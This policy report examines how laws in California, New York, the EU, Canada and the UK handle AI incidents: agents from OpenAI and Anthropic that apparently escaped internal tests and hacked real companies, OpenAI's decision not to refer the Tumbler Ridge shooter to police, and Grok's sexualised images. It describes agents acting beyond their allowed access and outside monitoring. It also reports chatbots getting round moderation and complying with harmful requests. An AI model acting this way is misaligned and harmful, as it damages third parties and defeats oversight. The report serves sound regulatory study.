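In addition to incident reports, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of any such assessments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the most explicit attempts to deal with internal use.

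If OpenAI sent a summary for the second quarter of 2026, that summary covered the weeks in which its staff saw the first warning signs. The public cannot find out whether it mentioned those signs, because the act exempts the summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. Officials who read a summary cannot easily check it. Kwon and Casper note that the act requires summaries but not the underlying test data, and that it provides no independent way to verify the summaries. The duty also covers only assessments that a company has made, so a company that did not study a risk has nothing to summarise.

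The act requires companies to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper doubt that anyone can say when development turns into regulated use. A few weeks of testing may not count as extensive use, even if it involves many agents. Mission Local reports that 1,200 agents found the message board where OpenAI's agents swapped advice, and that about 700 joined the attack.

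Under SB 53, a large developer can also face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own published framework, even if it had no incident to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework but did not apply it to these tests, that violation might be easier to prove than a failure to report an incident.

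New York's RAISE Act would not have changed much even if it had been in force. It shortens the deadline and requires large developers to register with the state, so New York will know which companies to ask. But it defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's law and Illinois's SB 315, and that definition arguably does not cover the first known case of unreleased AI systems hacking another company by themselves.

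### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI wants a broader law, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's best monitors were not running on its riskiest tests, but an annual audit could easily have come too late.

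In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act remain proposals. Another federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, shows how easily a law can miss models that a company uses only internally. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main sanction is to ban developers from deploying a model unless they comply, and it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the rules for years with a model it used only internally, and that the department might never learn the model existed.

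### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

European law is a closer fit. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack. The risks include those from developing a model as well as from selling it. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

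The act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a technology company does not clearly fit any of these categories. The theft of personal data might count as a breach of the rules on fundamental rights, and a costly clean-up might count as serious harm to property.

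The code of practice for general-purpose models fills much of this gap for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its list of reportable events includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which providers must report within five days of becoming aware of them. Kwon and Casper read the reporting duty as covering a model's whole life cycle, even if the company never releases the model.

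On 31 July an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI published one day after it made the connection to Hugging Face, so it met the five-day deadline if the period began then. If the period began in late May, when staff first saw an agent on the internet, or on 27 June, OpenAI was weeks late. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July and published six days later, so whether it met the deadline depends on which day it informed the Commission.

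Signatories to the code also commit to providing regular information about their models, but mostly about models for sale. Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a model report with its evaluation results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the safety framework, a general description of the company's procedures. The company also decides which risks are acceptable and which changes are large enough to matter. It could classify its own test environments as low-risk, which many people would have thought reasonable until July.

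Signatories also undertake to give independent outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time, though the code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined.

### The Commission's powers, in order

Providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. The Commission's powers involve four steps, and it has taken only the first so far.

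Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records that the act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

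Kwon and Casper point out that a power to demand documents is useful only to a regulator that knows what to ask for and whom to ask. The Commission knew because both companies had come forward.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It can demand access ranging from an API to source code and, under the July 2026 regulation, the weights.

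An evaluation can show what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but it is less useful for showing what happened in July. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the attack and restricted access to it. Before evaluators could run that model, the Commission would have to establish that the act covers it and then have OpenAI reactivate it.

Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before doing so, it can discuss the problem with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. For a hosted model, a withdrawal would work much as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 did. But a model that was never on the market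 cannot be withdrawn from it, so the useful power against dangerous internal testing is the power to require mitigation, such as better isolation or continuous monitoring. The Commission can use that power only if the act covers internal testing.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches of the act. It can also fine a provider that refuses access to a model, ignores a measure under Article 93, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for documents.

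Timing may limit the fines. The companies already had a duty to assess risk in May, June and July, but the Commission could not fine them until August. They would presumably argue that it cannot punish them for conduct that ended before the penalty applied. The Commission could reply that the duty was a year old by then, or could focus on weaknesses that continued after 2 August. This timing problem would not arise if a company gave a misleading answer to the October requests, because the penalty was in force by then. So lawyers for both companies have good reason to treat the replies as carefully as the incidents.

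When the powers took effect, the unit that would use them had a staff of 36, according to The Next Web.

### Is internal testing outside the act?

Whether the Commission can act on the incidents depends on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Commission has no power over either incident because both happened during tests. The Commission is still treating the matter as worth pursuing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes whether the act covers models that escape from testing as an open question.

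OpenAI has a good argument about its research model. It never put the model on the market or intended to. The act defines "putting into service" to include a provider's own use, which Kwon and Casper see as a sign that its drafters had internal use in mind. But that definition covers AI systems used in the EU for their intended purpose, which poorly describes a hacking test on OpenAI's research servers. Under one of the act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, the duties on models also should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The last condition may help the Commission if the agents took personal data.

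The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been supplying it to customers since 26 June, and in July Sol agents reproduced part of the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market by then, the exemption for testing before a model is placed on the market would not cover this testing. The same could be true of Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, depending on when each incident took place. Anthropic has said only that the earliest was in April.

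The Commission could also focus on the company's risk assessment instead of the test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this approach because it mentions risks from development. It also requires providers to evaluate their models, and it would be odd if the act made a company test a model for dangerous abilities but did not cover dangers from the test itself. But Article 55 binds a company as the provider of a particular model with systemic risk, so the Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model that the act covers.

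Two other arguments for the Commission seem weaker. The first is that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real systems. However, the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, in which a provider tries out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these attacks. The second is that the code of practice covers a model's whole life cycle, but a voluntary code can't extend the act to activities that the act excludes.

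The exemption probably protects experiments on a model that a company never releases, but not careless testing of one already on sale. This is uncomfortable because the unreleased model did most of the damage. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that companies could avoid the act by structuring commercial work as research. But a narrow exemption could burden much harmless experimentation, because a laboratory may train many models that it never sells.

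The Commission has not yet committed to any of these positions. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, which would make it easier to argue that the risk was European.

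### How deep an inspector needs to look

If the Commission does evaluate a model, it will have to decide how much access to demand. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model prompts and read its answers. In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors also need to examine and modify the model's internal workings, and to see documents about how the developer built and tested it.

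*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned that argument into a detailed taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Query-only access is the cheapest kind and the safest for the provider. Inspectors can use it to find jailbreaks and obvious dangerous abilities. But they can't try every prompt, so the results depend heavily on their skill, and they may miss behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. If they query the public version of a model, they also can't tell whether it gave a harmless answer because it lacks an ability or because a safeguard blocked that ability.

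The provider can solve that last problem by giving the inspector a version without safeguards, either by switching off the classifiers or by supplying a "helpful-only" model that it has not trained to refuse requests. Under the taxonomy, this is still black-box access, because the inspector sees only outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning. For investigating the summer's incidents, such a version would have been much better than the public product, because OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards.

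The next level, grey-box access, gives the inspector a partial view of a model's internal activity, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an inspector who can only send prompts might need tens of thousands of them to see it once or twice, while one who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate the risk from far fewer. Grey-box access can also let inspectors train the model further on their own examples, which often brings out abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

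White-box access lets an inspector do anything that someone with the weights could do, such as change the model's internal activity while it runs or retrain it toward a goal the inspector chooses. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which these methods found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. The inspector does not necessarily need a copy of the weights, because the provider can keep them on its own servers and offer the tools through an API, or let the inspector work on its premises.

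Inspectors need documents to learn some things that no amount of access to the model would reveal. Charnock and colleagues list training data, the model's tools and permissions, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. The most useful evidence about the summer's incidents falls under the fullest of their three levels of disclosure, which includes complete reports of internal evaluations and transcripts of adversarial tests. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing transcripts. An inspector with the weights of Opus 4.7 but no transcripts could have shown that the model was able to break into a company, but not that it had done so.

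The inspector also needs to be free to choose what to examine. METR and Redwood Research had unusually good access to OpenAI's records, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had noticed the first signs in May. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI acted responsibly. The Commission's powers are most useful for answering that second question, because it does not have to accept a company's terms to get access.

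Time limits also restrict what evaluators can test. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code of practice to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

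The taxonomy groups all this into three levels of access and matches them to three standards that the code mentions:

- "best practice" would mean queries and minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update;
- "the state of the art" would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a large jump in abilities;
- "more innovative" processes would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

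This matching is a proposal and does not appear in the code. A provider could argue that the lowest level is always "appropriate", but after July that argument would be weak for internal tests of hacking ability.

### Security objections

Providers have real reasons to resist deep access. An outsider can use the probabilities a model returns to work out parts of its design. Someone who learns how the classifiers work could sell or leak ways around them. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that has no safeguards to carry out an attack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may take know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

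Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods borrowed from other industries. They suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each evaluator needs, non-disclosure agreements, secure reading rooms, and one staff member to coordinate the visit. Keeping the weights on the provider's servers removes the worst risk, that someone steals the model. Tools that would let an evaluator run calculations on data without seeing it are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use at this scale.

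They recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there, but this conflicts with the July 2026 EU regulation, which lets the Commission require a provider to stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do. Stopping the logs prevents the provider from training its next model to pass the tests, but also leaves it with no record if an evaluator misuses the model. The Commission could keep the log itself and let an independent body examine it after a suspected leak.

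The objections are weaker for transcripts of past tests. Some contain dangerous details or victims' names, but a company can black these out, as Anthropic said it would do lightly in the first transcript it planned to publish. Volume is a larger difficulty, because thirty-six officials cannot read 141,006 test runs. They would have to search them with software or rely on the provider's search. OpenAI found in hindsight that its monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, were very effective at flagging activity like July's. If they had been running at the time, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

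## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: what OpenAI saw and the police did not

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school and shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

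OpenAI's controls partly worked. Its software flagged the account, its staff read the conversations, and the company closed the account. But a provider can only cut off access to its chatbot. The police, who could have visited the house and checked what guns were in it, did not know about the conversations.

### From flag to ban

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events of June 2025 in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI found a breach and closed the account, but it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral.

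Flags, bans and police referrals require different degrees of confidence. A flag has little effect on the user, so software can flag liberally. A provider needs only a breach of its rules to ban someone. A referral may send armed officers to someone's home, so it makes sense to require more evidence first.

Edelson, a law firm acting for plaintiffs, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the shooter's activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Its account relies on the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that two of the reviewers thought she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. No court has tested that allegation.

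She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary's letter says the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, as confirming that OpenAI contacted it after the attack.

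She may also have learned to make her chats look less alarming. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to present mass-shooting scenarios as fiction. If she did, a reviewer would have had to tell her apart from people who really were writing fiction.

### The threshold before and after

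In June 2025 OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before it referred a user to the police. Someone who talks about shootings for several days but never mentions a date may be a credible danger without being an imminent one. OpenAI may have been right that no attack was close. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring with the shooter, and according to their complaint, the pair's messages about preparations began in November 2025.

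But imminence is a strange test for a company that is about to close the account. If the danger grows later, the company will see it only if it recognises the user when she returns.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers now consider that a user may be about to commit violence even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so the company may have loosened its criteria before the attack. If it did, nobody seems to have rechecked the accounts it had already closed.

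It is hard to know what a referral would have achieved. Police had been to the family's home several times over mental health problems, most recently in spring 2025. In the previous two years they had also seized firearms there, then returned them to their lawful owner. An officer who knew this might have taken the conversations more seriously than a reviewer in California who had only the text. That is a good reason for a provider to refer people before it is sure they are dangerous. But the police already had worrying information of their own and had returned the guns.

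### Canada asks for answers

Canada had no binding AI law when the shooting happened, as the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026) notes. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had died in Parliament in January 2025. Federal ministers could still summon OpenAI to a meeting, and they did so on 24 February. They later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*.

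In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to flag violence, and work with the government on its referral criteria. The promises were useful, but the letter set no penalty for breaking them.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. By September Eby was accusing the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

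The province also wanted to read the conversations, but its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI had volunteered information to the RCMP, while the province, which was paying for the emergency response and a new school, did not have the chat history. The province sued on 21 September.

### Forty-one lawsuits

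The parents of a critically wounded girl had already sued in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Families filed seven more suits in federal court in San Francisco in April, and another 30 on 2 September. By mid-November, OpenAI and Altman were asking a judge there to dismiss 41 cases.

British Columbia took the legal theory for its lawsuit from the families' suits. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, compared the complaints and found that the province's eight claims have the same headings as the first eight in an April suit. British Columbia passed special statutes for its lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies, but in this case it relies on California's ordinary negligence law.

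The main claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

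OpenAI has the stronger argument under existing law. *Tarasoff* is an exception to the general rule that nobody has to protect strangers from a third person, and California has since limited therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. The plaintiffs would need a court to extend the duty to a new kind of defendant, and perhaps also to a threat with no named target. Their best fact is that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, because a company that knows nothing about a user is much harder to blame.

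Another claim, negligent undertaking, matters more to anyone who relies on providers' promises. The plaintiffs say OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly. Sharma points out that they may have to prove the authorities or the public relied on that commitment. If the claim succeeds, providers' safety statements will carry some legal weight, but providers will also have a reason to promise less.

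OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. That defence applies more naturally to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote ChatGPT selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. These figures help OpenAI defend the model's behaviour, but they also raise the question of why so many refusals did not lead to another review.

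The court may not reach any of this, because OpenAI argued first that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed. She ordered the amended complaints and related briefs to be placed on the public docket on 8 December, with narrow redactions for weapons instructions and third parties' names. The parties must still negotiate over the complete chat logs.

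Some people have asked a court for a warning before anyone is hurt. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off one user, tell her if he tried to return, and notify the police and other potential victims named in his chats. Unlike a general rule, a court order can be based on evidence about one person. But someone has to know about the danger to apply for an order, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew what OpenAI had read.

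### Permission without a duty

No statute in the United States or Canada clearly required OpenAI to report the account. Neither country requires ordinary citizens or companies to report every crime they think someone may commit. The law mostly governed whether OpenAI was allowed to report it.

In the United States, the main restriction is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which stops certain communications providers from disclosing what their users write. In an emergency, a provider may disclose messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's old threshold was close to this wording, and a cautious company might well have copied its standard from the exception.

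The exception is hard to apply to a Canadian case, because the act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A provider could give the messages to the FBI, which could pass them on to the RCMP. The act does allow a provider to give account details, such as a name and email address, directly to foreign police.

It is also doubtful whether the act covers ChatGPT. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it does, or that OpenAI lacked the power to consent to disclosure itself. The act lets the recipient of a message consent, and the recipient of a message to a chatbot is arguably the company that runs it. Her ruling was about sealing court files, so another judge may decide differently. If she is right, the act gives providers much less reason to stay silent than they might have thought.

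Canada's federal privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is more permissive. A company may go to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past or imminent crime. It may also disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but it must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Neither rule requires the company to disclose anything.

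Privacy law therefore does not seem to have stopped OpenAI. In the letter, O'Leary mentions users' privacy as a consideration but attributes the June decision to the company's own threshold.

The law on child sexual abuse material is much stricter. An American provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes reports to police in the United States and abroad. A very large provider can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. Canada has had a reporting law since 2011.

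Congress could define the duty to report child sexual abuse material fairly precisely because an image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can match it against known images. But a conversation about a shooting is usually legal, so the reviewer has to predict what its author will do. US law does not require providers to search even for abuse material. If it did, courts might treat providers as agents of the government and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. A law that ordered providers to scan all chats for violence would have the same problem.

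### How many flags would be right?

An invented example shows why prediction is so hard. A provider has 1 billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. That would be an impressive error rate, but it would still mean wrongly flagging about 100,000 people.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share of flags that are right |
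|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags accounts | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Reviewers remove 99% of the false flags | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| Reviewers remove only 90% of the false flags | 90 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 110 |

Nobody could responsibly send all 100,000 names to the police. Human review makes the list usable, and a large company can afford it because, at ten minutes per account, the work would take about ten people a year.

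One correct referral in 12 might be well worth it if it prevents a massacre. But the police would also investigate about 1,000 people for an attack they were never going to commit, and the detector would still miss ten attackers.

The example generously assumes that reviewers keep every true flag. If they wrongly cleared half of the 90 true flags, about 1 referral in 23 would be right and 55 attackers would go unreported. Tumbler Ridge was a failure of this kind, because the software found the account and people read it, but the company decided not to refer it.

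### Should the law require a report?

A duty to report would take that decision away from a company that may worry about bad publicity or losing customers. But if a provider risked a fine for each attacker it failed to report and no penalty for reporting a harmless user, its reviewers would refer anything doubtful to the police. In the example, mistaken referrals could rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and police might stop reading referrals carefully.

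Mistaken referrals would affect some groups more than others. People with violent intrusive thoughts, for example, may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and a police visit can go badly for someone in a mental health crisis. Some people will stop asking for help if they expect to be reported. A worldwide provider would also have to decide what to do about police forces that treat dissent as a threat to public safety.

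Dangerous users could also switch to another AI model. OpenAI told the court that Van Rootselaar, after several cautious answers, wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use a different model. It said her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is a defendant's account, and she was reacting to the answers, not to a fear of the police. But a reporting duty would presumably push some people the same way, and no provider monitors a downloaded open-weight model. Her return to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her is evidence against this worry, and many people who plan violence are not careful about where they write down their plans.

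European law already takes a middle course. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime must be likely but need not be imminent. The same act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and in any case the article did not protect people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

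A rule like this looks better than a duty to scan everything or no duty at all. It would apply once a provider's own reviewers suspected a serious crime, so the provider could not overrule them for commercial reasons. Reports could go to a clearinghouse with trained staff, as reports of child abuse do, instead of to the nearest police station. Providers would need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes. But a provider could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer accounts, so an authority would also need a way to check how much it reviews.

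### What providers publish about misuse

In June 2025, a Canadian official could have learned little from OpenAI's publications about how it dealt with violent users. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish occasional reports on misuse, mostly about influence campaigns, scams and hacking by accounts they have banned. Investigators can learn criminals' methods from these reports. But each company chooses which cases to publish, so an outsider cannot tell whether ten published cases are all the company found or a small fraction of them.

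Providers also publish regular statistics. OpenAI publishes the number of government requests for user data, including emergency requests, and the number of reports it makes of child sexual abuse material, which was about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. Police make emergency requests when they already know that something is wrong, so the count of those requests leaves out cases that only the provider knows about.

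In the letter, O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but did not say which figures OpenAI would release. The number of referrals to each country's police would be a good start, because the police could check it against their own files. Outsiders can already compare a company's count of its child abuse material reports with the American clearinghouse's count, because the clearinghouse publishes how many reports it receives from each company.

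Even an accurate count of referrals would not have revealed OpenAI's decision not to refer Van Rootselaar. Her account would have appeared, if at all, as one more ban. To find the decision, an authority would have needed to read a sample of the cases that OpenAI's staff had reviewed and decided not to refer. In October, the European Commission asked providers how they monitor the use of their models. That comes closer than anything Canada had, but a provider can describe its procedure accurately and still leave out a bad decision. British Columbia is suing OpenAI to try to learn how it made the decision about Van Rootselaar.

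## Grok's sexualised images: restricting a feature after the harm

Anyone on the internet could see what users asked Grok for and what they got, whereas only OpenAI had seen the conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX and taken the name SpaceXSI. People can use Grok through its own app and website, but it also replies to users who tag its account on Musk's social network X.

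Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia cited in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Complaints followed after an "edit image" button was added. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, users were altering other people's pictures with prompts such as "remove her clothes". When users made these requests by tagging Grok's account, it posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures appeared to show children.

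### Counting the images

In the most widely cited estimate, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Two American states now rely on these figures in court, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

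The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X, sorted them and scaled up the results. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by a fifth in either direction by chance. The 3 million figure has a much smaller sampling error but depends on what the group counted as sexualised. The group did not analyse the prompts, so it could not tell how many images began as photographs of real people.

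AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week beginning 25 December and used an AI model to classify the images Grok had produced. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

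Neither study measured how many of the images were illegal. A picture of a woman in a bikini may not meet a country's legal definition of an intimate image, and some of the people in the 2% may have been 18. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images was illegal, that would be 300,000 images.

### Three restrictions in two weeks

In early January, X's Safety account warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted the feature.

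| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X makes and edits images only for paying users | Free requests in public replies | Requests from subscribers; X's separate edit button; the Grok app and website |
| 14 January | Grok's account no longer edits photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Most of the public undressing on X | The app and website |
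| 14 January | Grok on X does not generate images of real people in underwear or similar clothing for users in countries where this is illegal | New images of this kind from those countries | Users in other countries; the app and website |

The paywall drew the most criticism. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* pointed out that X was charging some users to edit images instead of blocking harmful results. The British prime minister's office said X had merely made creating unlawful images a premium service.

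With the paywall, far fewer people could use the feature, and payment cards gave the police something to trace. But Grok would still make the same pictures for subscribers. A subscription did not change whether an image was lawful, and the company now earned money from the people who wanted these pictures.

The technical block of 14 January was a much better measure because it applied to the pictures themselves. Reuters reporters then tested what Grok would still do. They gave it photographs of themselves and their colleagues, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same requests, so xAI can't easily argue that the problem was technically impossible to solve.

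In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. The images are evidence that xAI was bad at removing them, though some may predate the restrictions. In November Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make such images and advised users on avoiding its moderation.

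### The UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, a deadline X met. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and the following week sent X the first of several legally binding requests for information (Ofcom, 2026).

The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates services on which users share content with one another, and it doesn't directly ban companies from offering image editors. It requires X to assess the risk that people in the UK will come across illegal content, and to update that assessment before making a significant change to the service. X must also take proportionate steps to keep certain kinds of illegal content away from UK users, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. X must remove such content swiftly once it learns of it.

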